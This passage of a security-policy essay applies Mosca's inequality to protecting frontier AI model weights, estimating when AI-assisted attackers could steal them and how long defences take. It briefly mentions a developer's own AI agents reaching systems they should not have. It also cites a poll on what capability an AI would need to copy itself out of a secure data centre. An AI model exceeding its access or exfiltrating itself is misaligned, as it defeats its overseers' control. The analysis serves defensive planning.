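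Repeated attempts also help less in a real theft than on a test network, where a model that fails can start again without a defender learning from the attempt. After a failed theft, the defender may close the route, replace the passwords and watch more closely.

Other ways of stealing weights depend on people and physical access. AI can help a spy choose which employee to approach, but a person still has to offer the bribe or take the job. A planted employee may need years to earn enough trust to get near the weights, and better AI doesn't shorten that time. If this kind of work makes up a third of an operation's effort, an AI that did everything else instantly and for free would reduce the total by only two-thirds.

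These limits are most reassuring about theft methods that only states could use before, and less reassuring about ordinary network intrusion, where AI is improving quickly and many attackers can take part.

### Defenders have the same tools

Software makers can use the same AI models as attackers to find the same flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, the operating system that most servers use, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later, so defenders may have had only a few months to fix flaws before those attacks increased.

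Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders because they can use AI more freely. A hospital that lets an AI agent repair its live systems risks an outage, whereas an attacker has little to lose if an agent breaks something. Even when a software maker fixes a flaw in a day, its customers may take months to install the update. Chismon is probably right about most organisations.

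An AI developer is better placed than most organizations to defend itself. It has its strongest model before anyone else does, can use that model without safeguards to attack its own network and find flaws, and employs people who can install a fix the same day. It also has an unusual weakness, since its own AI agents work inside that network and some have already accessed systems they shouldn't have.

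Some defences depend less on the attacker's skill. A model that is very good at hacking still can't send data through a cable faster than the hardware allows, or physically enter a guarded room. As attackers get better at exploiting software, these defences become more valuable relative to those that rely on flawless software.

### Putting dates on Z

For protection against leading states, Z is already zero, because they have skilled hackers with or without AI. It is uncertain when much weaker attackers will catch up with them. Extending METR's trend from 27 hours to the longer tasks that a serious operation may contain would give a rough estimate.

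| Assumption | One month of skilled work (170 hours) | One year of skilled work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| Horizon doubles every 8 months | August 2028 | January 2031 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months, but real horizons are 33 times shorter | March 2029 | April 2030 |

The last row applies the larger part of Naam's criticism to METR's figure. Even an error that large delays the dates by only about a year and a half, because the horizon is growing quickly. The delay would be longer if Naam is right that the gap between projections and real work is widening. All the dates are for 50% success by the best public models, so criminals who depend on open-weight models would have the same capability some months later.

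A state operation may involve far more than a year of work. The SL5 Task Force plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. But much of that work consists of separate pieces that different people can do at the same time, and a criminal could give those pieces to many copies of a model. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so the table applies to the longest indivisible piece. No published study estimates how long that piece is in a theft of weights.

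Forecasts go out of date quickly. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra (2026) called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original guess, although METR had switched to harder tasks by then. The possible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so a planner who reacted to each new measurement would have changed the schedule several times for little reason.

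Officials expect AI-enabled hacking to become a problem sooner than most of the dates in the table. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, said in June 2026 that AI would transform hacking within months. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Neither forecast is about model weights, and a power company with old equipment is an easier target than a leading AI developer.

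For a developer at SL3, mid-2027 is a reasonable earliest date for Z. By then, criminals may be able to download a model that can autonomously break into a fairly well-defended network. If stealing weights mainly requires avoiding detection for weeks, the date could be 2029 or later, because models have shown little progress at this.

A developer can narrow this range by testing its own defences. It could build an isolated copy of its network, have its own security team defend it, and have its newest model try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. If the model succeeds, criminals with an open-weight model may be able to do the same four to seven months later. If it fails repeatedly, the developer probably has at least that long, and can repeat the test with its next model.

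## What an attacker could take from an AI developer now and use later

A developer that attacks its own network with its newest model learns roughly when outsiders could do the same, but not what an attacker has already taken or left behind. Post-quantum planners worry about past theft because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the encryption fails. An attacker could likewise steal encrypted copies of an AI developer's weights and decrypt them later. The attacker could also take a login to use later, an unencrypted model that becomes more useful after the theft, or the knowledge of how to train the next model.

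### Encrypted copies of the weights

Developers send weights over networks more often than one might expect. While training its Composer 2 model, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also ran the model on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, it uploaded the changes in the weights to cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says each update was a few gigabytes, for a model with about a trillion weights. An update is little use without the version it modifies, so an eavesdropper would have to capture a full copy at some point and every update after that.

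When weights are sent over a network, AES normally encrypts them with a key from a public-key exchange, as it does other traffic. An attacker with a quantum computer would break the exchange, and doing so takes the same work whether it protects an email or a terabyte of data. Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out that TLS 1.3 can change keys during a long connection, but it calculates each new key from the previous one. Whoever breaks the opening exchange can therefore decrypt everything that follows.

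The size of the file mostly helps the eavesdropper. Large transfers stand out even when encrypted, and a two-terabyte model fits on about $10 worth of tape. Scarce quantum computing time would protect most people's web browsing, but it would protect weights much less because an attacker needs to break so few keys to get something very valuable. If a developer split a model across 500 parallel connections, an attacker would need about three days to break all the keys at nine minutes per key, or about three weeks at an hour per key.

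A quantum computer would be little help in decrypting copies taken from storage, because stored files usually have only symmetric encryption, with the key held in a separate system. It would help more if the storage system encrypts the file's key with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography and keeps the encrypted key beside the file, since an attacker who breaks the public key can then open the file. Developers should check whether their storage systems do this.

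A thief could also take the encrypted file now and steal its key years later, which requires no quantum computer. The developer can prevent this by re-encrypting its own copy under a new key and destroying every copy of the old one. The stolen file then stays unreadable as long as AES remains unbroken. Destroying the key does not protect a recorded transfer, because the recording contains public numbers that a code-breaking quantum computer could use to work out the key.

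Replacing the key exchange is the only real way to protect transfers from later decryption. Switching to ML-KEM adds only a little over two kilobytes to a connection that may carry terabytes. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether their 2027 migrations include the links that carry weights.

### Access planted before it is needed

An attacker can also break in without taking anything and keep a way to return, such as a working password, help from an employee or a hidden program on a server. An attacker who gains access in 2026 and keeps it until 2029 can take whatever the developer has by then, rather than just a 2026 model.

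State hackers have shown this kind of patience elsewhere. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications companies. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis, rather than carrying out ordinary espionage. It relied heavily on stolen logins and the networks' own administrative tools, which left little malicious software to find. There is no public evidence of anything similar at an AI developer, but an attacker there would have much the same reason to wait, because the target will be more valuable later.

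Hidden access doesn't last forever. If a developer had a 5% chance each month of finding a given foothold, half the footholds would be gone after about 13 months and only 16% would survive three years. An attacker with ten independent footholds would still have an 82% chance of keeping at least one for three years. The 5% is invented, and a real attacker's footholds would probably not be independent, because finding one often leads investigators to the others.

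The developer can keep searching for a foothold after an attacker plants it, because the foothold is on the developer's own machines. It can't do this with a recording, which the attacker holds. The developer's search tools improve every few months, so a foothold hidden with 2026 techniques has to evade 2028 tools to remain usable that year.

Stronger defenses don't remove an intruder who is already inside. A developer that moves its weights to an isolated network could bring the intruder along if it reuses old servers and accounts. To prevent this, it would have to start with clean equipment and new logins, and re-vet anyone it hired under weaker standards. Any estimate of the migration time should include this work.

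### Models that improve after the theft

A thief with unencrypted weights can run the model immediately, and may get more out of it later as people discover better ways to train and prompt models. Open-weight models show roughly how much a stolen model might improve, because outsiders can work on them just as a thief could.

Composer 2, for example, began as Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026. By March, Cursor had trained it further, first on a large collection of code and then by rewarding good solutions to programming tasks. Its score on CursorBench, a test based on the work of Cursor's own engineers, rose from 36.0% to 61.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2%. Its score on the public Terminal-Bench rose from 47.3% to 61.7%.

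Cursor trained the model for the kind of work that CursorBench measures, so the first gain probably overstates how much the model improved. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, a later model built on the same Kimi weights, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

Few criminals could afford this, since Cursor used computing clusters in several regions. Smaller improvements can take very little computing. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an open model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using eight hours on one high-end chip and no help from a stronger model. The puzzles came from a competition for high school students, so the result is better evidence of how easily a weak model improves than of how it would perform against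 a defended network.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found much less room for improvement in a model that already had extensive training as a general agent. Neither extra training on hacking nor access to web browsing significantly raised its performance. Most of its failures came from weak general abilities rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. The results probably differ because a thief gains least when the developer has already trained the model extensively as an agent. A frontier model in late 2026 has had a great deal of such training, so cheap methods may add little, although a well-funded thief could still do what Cursor did.

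These gains affect which models a developer should guard more than how long it should guard them. A model that falls just short of a dangerous capability when its developer tests it may gain that capability in a thief's hands a year later, so the tests need a margin for later improvements. But the thief's lead over everyone else doesn't necessarily grow, because the same methods also improve the models that anyone can download.

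### Training methods and other secrets

A developer knows many things that aren't in the weights, such as how to prepare its data, which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Some of this knowledge fits in a sentence. For example, Cursor found that it had to use exact division with one compact number format, because a faster approximation made training fail after roughly a hundred steps. The approximation did no harm with another format. Cursor published this, but if a company had kept it secret, its rivals might have had to learn it from their own failed runs.

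A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because they are large, but it offers no such protection for training code. At one megabyte a second, an attacker could take ten megabytes of code in ten seconds. Even for weights, the limit helps less than it appears to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression could cut the transfer time from months to days. RAND judged weights more tractable to defend and left architecture, source code and training data out of its study, though it called their secrecy crucial to a developer's overall security.

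Secrets of this kind are less immediately dangerous than weights because the thief still has to train a model. That takes data and enormous computing power, which rules out most criminals and leaves rival companies and states. For them, a method can be worth more than a model because they can use it repeatedly. Cursor, for example, reused its Composer 2 recipe to make Composer 2.5.

A method loses its value when someone publishes it, rediscovers it or finds a better one. No one seems to have measured how long that usually takes. One to three years seems plausible for a good idea, but some ideas must leak within weeks when an employee changes jobs.

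### The open-weight lag as a measure of shelf life

Stolen weights lose most of their commercial value once anyone can download an equally good model. The time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones is therefore a reasonable first estimate of X, and several groups have measured it.

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, which combines many tests. For hacking alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with older American ones. An independent analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

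| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

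The private tests are probably the better guide to commercial value. Questions from public tests end up in training data, which makes models look better than they are. Cursor's results show the same pattern. On a public programming test, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 68.3%, but on Cursor's private test, CursorBench, they scored 36.0% and 56.5%.

The four-month figure also looks a little short compared with Epoch AI's other numbers. Epoch AI describes the average gap in ability as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier.

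A stolen model therefore seems likely to keep its commercial value for about four to ten months after release. A thief who takes it before release also gets the months until then. A lead of constant length may also become more valuable. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about twice as long as models without it, and a model with a ten-month lead can handle tasks about seven times as long.

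The estimate depends on the continued release of strong open-weight models. If the leading open-weight developers stopped releasing them, a stolen model would keep its value until closed competitors overtook it. Even then, a thief might prefer the older model because they could run it unmonitored.

### Why danger lasts longer than commercial value

A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon will still be able to do so after better models appear. Hacking ability loses value somewhat faster, because software makers fix the flaws that older models can find, but an older model can still do harm after a newer one is released.

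A theft adds less harm once a model with similar abilities is freely available. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A criminal who stole a closed model to do the same thing would gain little that wasn't already free. By this measure, the shelf life of a dangerous ability is the time until someone publishes an equally dangerous model, which currently seems to be four to seven months for hacking.

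This works only if open-weight developers include the dangerous ability in the models they release. At the moment they seem to withhold little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models tested alongside it.

Developers or governments might one day agree to withhold models that could help cause mass casualties. A free equivalent might then not appear for many years, and a closed model with that ability would have to stay secret until then. Keeping dangerous models unpublished would therefore make each remaining copy more important to guard. A planner can use the open-weight lag to estimate the shelf life of hacking ability, but for biological weapons it would be safer to assume decades.

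Developers may keep the weights for that long too. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving every model it releases, and every model it uses widely inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and the possibility that models have interests. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no comparable steps at other AI companies. Those companies may still keep old weights without announcing it.

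An archive of retired models contains some that nobody would bother to steal and will eventually contain some that could do great harm. A retired model is easier to protect than one in daily use because it can be kept encrypted on a disconnected disk, with the key divided among several people. RAND notes that customers expect frontier models to be online all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate them. But Anthropic hopes to keep some retired models available to the public, and those would need the same protection as current ones.

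### Which protections have to come first

An attacker who becomes capable in 2029 can decrypt a transfer recorded in 2026 or use a login stolen in 2026, but can't go back and break into the developer's 2026 network. Developers therefore need to address recorded transfers, stolen logins and backdoors before the stronger attacker arrives.

For recorded transfers, the deadline is the date of the code-breaking attack minus the shelf life of the weights. If the shelf life is ten months and the attack comes in 2030, a developer could wait until 2029, but waiting would be foolish because the new key exchange takes few resources. A shelf life of decades leaves no time to wait. Planted access has no deadline that can be calculated this way. A developer has to find it before the attacker uses it, so the search should start now and continue after the new defences are in place.

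Unencrypted weights and training methods follow the looser rule for signatures, under which stronger defences only have to be working by the time the stronger attacker arrives. This is because an attacker has to get past the defences in place at the time of the theft. States that can already break in are a separate and more urgent problem. The deadline for stronger defences applies to everything the developer still stores, including archives, so a model trained in 2026 may need the defences of 2029.

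Some training secrets also fall under the stricter rule, because employees discuss them over encrypted connections that an eavesdropper can record. Reading those discussions would probably require breaking thousands of keys, whereas getting a complete copy of the weights might require breaking only a few hundred. But a good training method could stay useful after a model of the same age had lost its value, so the migration should cover the company's messages and calls as well as the links that carry its weights.

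## The inequality worked through for model weights

Nobody appears to have applied Mosca's inequality to model weights in print, although several people have made much the same comparison in words. For direct theft, the test is whether the migration time, Y, exceeds the time to threat, Z. If an attacker can collect something now and use it later, the test is whether X + Y exceeds Z.

The calculations below are illustrations. METR has measured how long a task AI models can handle and how fast that length grows, but most of the other inputs are guesses.

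### A first calculation

Suppose the longest indivisible piece of a theft would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. The best public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested have a time horizon of 27 hours, and that horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Reaching 160 hours takes log₂(160 ÷ 27) doublings, or about 2.57. Z is 2.57 × 3.6, or about 9 months, so the threat arrives around the end of August 2027.

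Suppose also that the stronger defences take 24 months to build, the low end of Nevo's estimate for a national programme. A developer that starts in December 2026 would finish about 15 months after the threat arrives. To finish in time, it would have needed to start around September 2025.

This Z applies to an attacker who can use the best public models without their safeguards. Criminals who have to wait for an equally good open-weight model would get it four to seven months later, so their Z is 13 to 16 months and the developer is 8 to 11 months late.

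Suppose someone who has recorded transfers of weights can break the key exchange at the end of 2030, about 48 months away. A shelf life of 10 months plus a 6-month upgrade comes to 16 months, which passes the test easily. A shelf life of 20 years fails it however quickly the developer upgrades.

Training methods need a variant of the rule. States can probably steal them already, so the date that matters is when a stolen method becomes dangerous. Suppose that date is three years away, a method stays useful for two years, and protecting it takes two years. Any method stolen after year 1 will still be useful in year 3, and the protection won't be ready until year 2, so methods are exposed for a year. Weights that stay useful for only ten months would be safe on the same schedule, because any copy stolen before year 2 would be out of date by year 3.

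Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that developers were already working out the methods for much stronger future models, so those methods needed the highest security years before the weights did. A later RAND report on these "algorithmic insights" adds that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

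### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how early or late the defences would be under different assumptions, all in months.

| Longest piece of the theft | Horizon doubles every | Z | If Y is 12 | If Y is 24 | If Y is 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 3.6 months | 9 | 3 late | 15 late | 27 late |
| 160 hours | 7 months | 18 | 6 early | 6 late | 18 late |
| 3,000 hours | 3.6 months | 24 | 12 early | On time | 12 late |
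| 3,000 hours | 7 months | 48 | 36 early | 24 early | 12 early |
| 15,000 hours | 3.6 months | 33 | 21 early | 9 early | 3 late |
| 15,000 hours | 7 months | 64 | 52 early | 40 early | 28 early |

The two larger task lengths come from a poll in Dean (2025), *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop. In January 2025, about ten participants in a security forecasting session estimated that to copy itself out of an SL4 data centre, an AI would have to be capable of about a year's work by a team of five top hackers. Dean puts that year at 3,000 hours. METR times individuals, and one person might need up to 15,000 hours to do the team's work. The poll is small and assumes the AI starts inside the data centre, but unlike the 160-hour figure, it concerns weights leaving a well-defended site.

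The length of the task matters most. Raising it from 160 to 15,000 hours moves Z by 24 months if horizons double quickly and by 46 months if they double slowly. Changing the doubling time moves Z by 9 months for the shortest task and 31 months for the longest. Each month added to Y shifts the answer by one month, and Y varies by 24 months across the table. Y is the only one of the three that a developer can do much to change directly.

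METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketched a possible return to that rate by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate shows no sign of that slowdown, so the 3.6-month rows are better supported for now.

Other errors in the measurements matter less. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47%, which would bring Z forward by one or two months. Using a different set of tasks makes a larger difference. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, based on unusual machine-learning problems, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, compared with about 12 in METR's measurements. It also finds slower growth, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months. If that trend continued from February 2026, horizons would reach 160 hours in December 2026, or about now.

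Naam's criticism would change the answer more than any of these. If real horizons are 33 times shorter than measured ones, the first calculation comes out three months early instead of fifteen months late.

Trends deserve some trust over about a year. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the leading developers' industry body, Frontier Model Forum, describes an early 2025 forecast that scores on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Most leading models then scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Such checks cover forecasts of nine months but not the far longer 64 months, so the reassuring rows at the bottom of the table deserve the least confidence.

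### What waiting a year costs

A chance of theft that rises every year is more realistic than a risk that starts all at once in August 2027. Suppose a developer with today's defences has a 5% chance of having a leading model stolen in 2027, 10% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 40% in 2030. Suppose also that the new defences take two years to build and then cut each year's chance to a fifth.

| Work starts | Defences ready | Chance of at least one theft in 2027–2030 |
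|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | End of 2027 | 18% |
| December 2026 | End of 2028 | 24% |
| December 2027 | End of 2029 | 37% |
| December 2028 | End of 2030 | 59% |

Waiting until December 2027 adds about 13 percentage points to the risk, compared with about 7 for the previous year's delay and about 22 for one more year. The increase grows because each delay leaves the developer unprotected for one more year at the end, when attackers are strongest. A developer deciding today whether to wait should therefore look at the risk in 2029, even if the risk in 2027 is low, because the defences can't be ready before 2029.

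These odds are invented, but they are roughly consistent with what specialists expect. If four such companies kept today's defences and thefts were independent, the chance that at least one lost a model by the end of 2029 would be 78%. Dean reports that 21 of 27 people polled at an AI security workshop in November 2024 agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Attendees at such workshops are presumably more worried than most people.

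If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, a 13-percentage-point increase in the risk adds $1.3 billion to the expected loss, and waiting makes sense only if it saves more than that. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* why a company might put its own loss much lower. If the public never learns of a theft, users and national security may suffer while the company loses neither money nor reputation. A company that counts only its own losses will wait too long, even if it calculates them correctly.

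### Who has argued for starting early

The first well-known version of the argument is Aschenbrenner's. *Lock Down the Labs* estimated that securing weights would probably take "many years of lead times" and that AI would be as capable as people in three or four years. It concluded that a crash effort had to begin at once. In the same year, RAND wrote more cautiously that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require investments "starting today" that were much larger than companies seemed likely to make.

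In the 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said the infrastructure had to be in place within one to two years, but the task force hoped to make it available within three. She said the effort was probably "about three years late". A member of the AI safety group Apollo Research wrote in *Implications of the AI Security Gap* that companies were probably further from SL5 than from building models that needed it.

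The AI 2027 scenario gives dates for the gap. Dean has China stealing the leading American model in early 2027 and the American developer reaching SL5 near the end of that year. Getting there from SL3 takes about 12 months of top-priority government effort. There is little evidence for the 12-month estimate. Ten poll participants gave a 33% chance that the government would intervene and reach SL5 within six months of discovering a theft, and Dean chose a longer period. The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. Dean expected the leading American company to be at SL3 in December 2026, close to where the *Financial Times* report placed OpenAI and Anthropic.

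Most of these writers compare the time needed for defence with the date when models become dangerous or valuable. The first calculation above instead uses the date when weaker attackers become capable. These dates can be years apart. By the earlier one, a developer needs defences only against attackers who could do real harm with the model available then.

### Who thinks the danger is overrated

In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee says low-skilled attackers are very unlikely to get enough help from AI to steal weights from a leading developer, though they might if hacking comes to favour attackers heavily. He also suggests that an attacker may get only one chance. If he is right, Z for criminals might be so large that no plausible Y would exceed it, and states would be the main threat. AI models have solved test networks, which counts against his view, but their poor record at evading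 detection supports it.

His other objection, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, is that a buyer would have little reason to pay $100 million for a stolen frontier model if a free one is only a couple of months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the gap has stayed at about six months for several years. A short gap weakens the commercial motive for theft, but it doesn't reduce the danger from an ability that open-weight developers have not yet reproduced.

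The security engineer Alec Muffett is more dismissive, calling RAND's recommendations great security policy but "utterly useless in the real world" for something like frontier weights. Muffett compares such weights to Unix, an operating system that went from being revered to being a commodity. Old model weights do quickly become commodities, but a developer needs to keep a model secret only until then, which is much easier than keeping it secret forever.

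### There is no finished standard to install

For a bank, Y is mostly the time needed to install available software that supports ML-KEM, which planners can estimate from earlier migrations. An AI developer can't buy SL5 as a product, so Y also includes research, which may take much longer than planned or fail. If no defence can stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, as some of RAND's experts believed, the inequality fails for every start date and can't help a developer choose one.

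The post-quantum programme also began before its standards were finished, and could start with work that any standard would require. A developer can likewise find every copy of its weights, restrict who can reach them and limit outgoing data before anyone settles the design of a new chip. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds that incomplete security is still useful, because terrorists are less likely to get a model that only one or two states can steal than one that many groups can steal. This reply works for the first part of the job, but nobody can yet give a reliable Y for the whole job.

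### Attackers improve a little at a time

RAND describes its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum. On this view, weights will not become unsafe on any single day, so a deadline based on such a day is artificial. The rising-risk calculation mostly avoids this problem because it needs only a chance of theft for each year. A developer can also work out a separate Z for each class of attacker.

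Gradual improvement creates a harder problem, however. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a defence that makes the hardest part of a theft ten times longer delays attackers by only 12 months, and one that doubles the work delays them by 3.6 months. An organisation that installs ML-KEM expects it to last for decades, because making a lattice problem slightly larger adds enormously to an attacker's work. But a developer that relies on making its network harder to hack has to keep multiplying the difficulty to maintain the same level of protection, so its migration never quite ends.

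Defences that don't depend on the attacker's skill avoid this problem. The comparison with post-quantum cryptography therefore works best for physical limits, isolated networks and control over who enters the building. These defences also take the longest to build, so they benefit most from a deadline.

### Able states may already succeed

For the leading states, Z may be zero. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible national AI programme, says that China and other powers have probably already penetrated the leading American developers. It offers no public proof of stolen weights. If Z is zero, any Y is too long, and the inequality shows only that the developer is late.

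States still have to choose their targets. The head of Palisade Research explained in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that advanced states can get into almost anything, but that doing so is expensive. Each use of an undiscovered software flaw may reveal it, and finding a replacement can cost millions of dollars. Aschenbrenner argues from this that developers only need to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making. He expected that effort to grow as China's leaders recognised the value of AI.

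Z for a state would then be the time until the state makes a particular developer a top priority. Doing so is a political decision with no trend to extrapolate, and a foreign government would not announce it. The developer can more easily estimate when it will have a model that the government would badly want, and use that date instead.

### AI may shorten the work

Defenders' use of AI could make Y much shorter than past experience suggests. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights* expects AI to speed up some security work dramatically before anyone needs SL5. It concludes that developers should start with the tasks AI won't help with much and those that make later automation possible.

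If a 24-month programme consists of 12 months of software work followed by 12 months of construction, hardware and vetting, making the software work four times faster with AI cuts the total to 15 months. Even if AI did the software work instantly, the programme would take 12 months, which is longer than the nine months in the first calculation. If the two parts run in parallel and each takes 24 months, faster software work does not shorten the programme.

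AI-written security software also starts out little tested. To reach SL5, a developer has to replace a lot of outside software with tools it builds itself. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that new internal tools usually have more undiscovered flaws than popular public ones, because fewer people have used them. Its author expects AI to help find those flaws but thinks the disadvantage will last at least a couple of years.

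The possibility of faster work is therefore a good reason to postpone some of the software, but not the building. In the poll that Dean reports, only 6 of 27 people agreed that SL5 would take less than six months if the government made it the country's top defence priority and gave it a budget of more than $100 billion.

### Each new model resets the clock

A developer that finishes its defences late loses less than a hospital that finishes post-quantum migration late, because the hospital's stolen records stay sensitive for decades. If the defences in the first calculation are 15 months late, they are ready around the end of 2028, and any model stolen before then has lost most of its commercial value by about October 2029. From then on, the developer's current models are ones the new defences have protected, so finishing late is much better than never finishing.

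The loss could be permanent if the stolen model can do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner worries most about this kind of theft, because the thief could use the model to build better ones and never have to steal again. Anthropic considers such a model plausible as soon as early 2027, which is earlier than any Z in the table. A developer that expects to build one should therefore plan for the date the model finishes training, even if the theft of an ordinary model would do only temporary damage.

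### Strong security slows research

Strict security slows work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes how AI researchers would have to wait for approval to run experiments, would see fewer of their colleagues' results, and would be unable to take large amounts of data out of a test in case it revealed the weights. These restrictions might hurt safety research more than other work, because much safety research consists of experiments on the most capable model available, and the best way to keep that model secure is to give few people access to it.

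Aschenbrenner replies that America would do better to keep 90% of its research speed and all of its lead than to keep all its speed and have every result stolen. Whether this holds for a single company depends on the length of its lead. A 10% slowdown for two years sets a company back 2.4 months. If the company is six months ahead and a theft would erase its lead, security has to lower the chance of that theft by at least 40 percentage points to justify the slowdown. If the company is two years ahead, 10 points is enough. Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead by default, but the measured gap to open-weight models is well under a year, so on commercial grounds alone his argument is weaker now than when he made it.

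Brundage and AI Lab Watch conclude that companies have to act together, since one that slows down alone falls behind the rest. Brundage adds that companies can reduce the burden by sharing security research. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests, without claiming this is likely, that secure weights would make winning the race more valuable and losing it worse, because the loser could no longer steal the winner's model. AI Lab Watch expects roughly the opposite, since a developer whose work rivals can steal immediately has no lead to use for safety.

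Separating preparation from use resolves much of the disagreement. The proposal for a national security sprint published by IFP, a think tank, points out that building the option of strong security doesn't by itself slow research. Research slows when researchers have to work inside the new system. Y is the time needed for preparation, so the inequality supports starting to build early but gives little guidance on when researchers should start using the system.

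### Developers can see the threat first

An AI developer can test its newest model against a copy of its own defences, and so measure Z instead of forecasting it. Post-quantum planners cannot do this, because they have no way to try out a code-breaking quantum computer before attackers have one.

The measurement gives limited warning. If open-weight models follow seven months behind, a developer that waits until its own model succeeds will start a 24-month programme with seven months left and finish 17 months late. That is worse than the first calculation, in which the developer started in December 2026. To finish on time, the developer needs to have at most seven months of work left when its model succeeds, so it has to begin the first 17 months of work based on a forecast. The SL5 Task Force's plan fits this well, since it would leave only a six-month switch for the end.

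Defences that pass a test may also fail against the next generation of models. On AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding in every finished run within one generation, so a developer that had relied on the earlier result would have had no warning. Partial results, such as how far each model got and which defence stopped it, would be more useful. A developer could also lengthen the warning by delaying the release of a model that beats its defences, but only until a competitor trained one as good.
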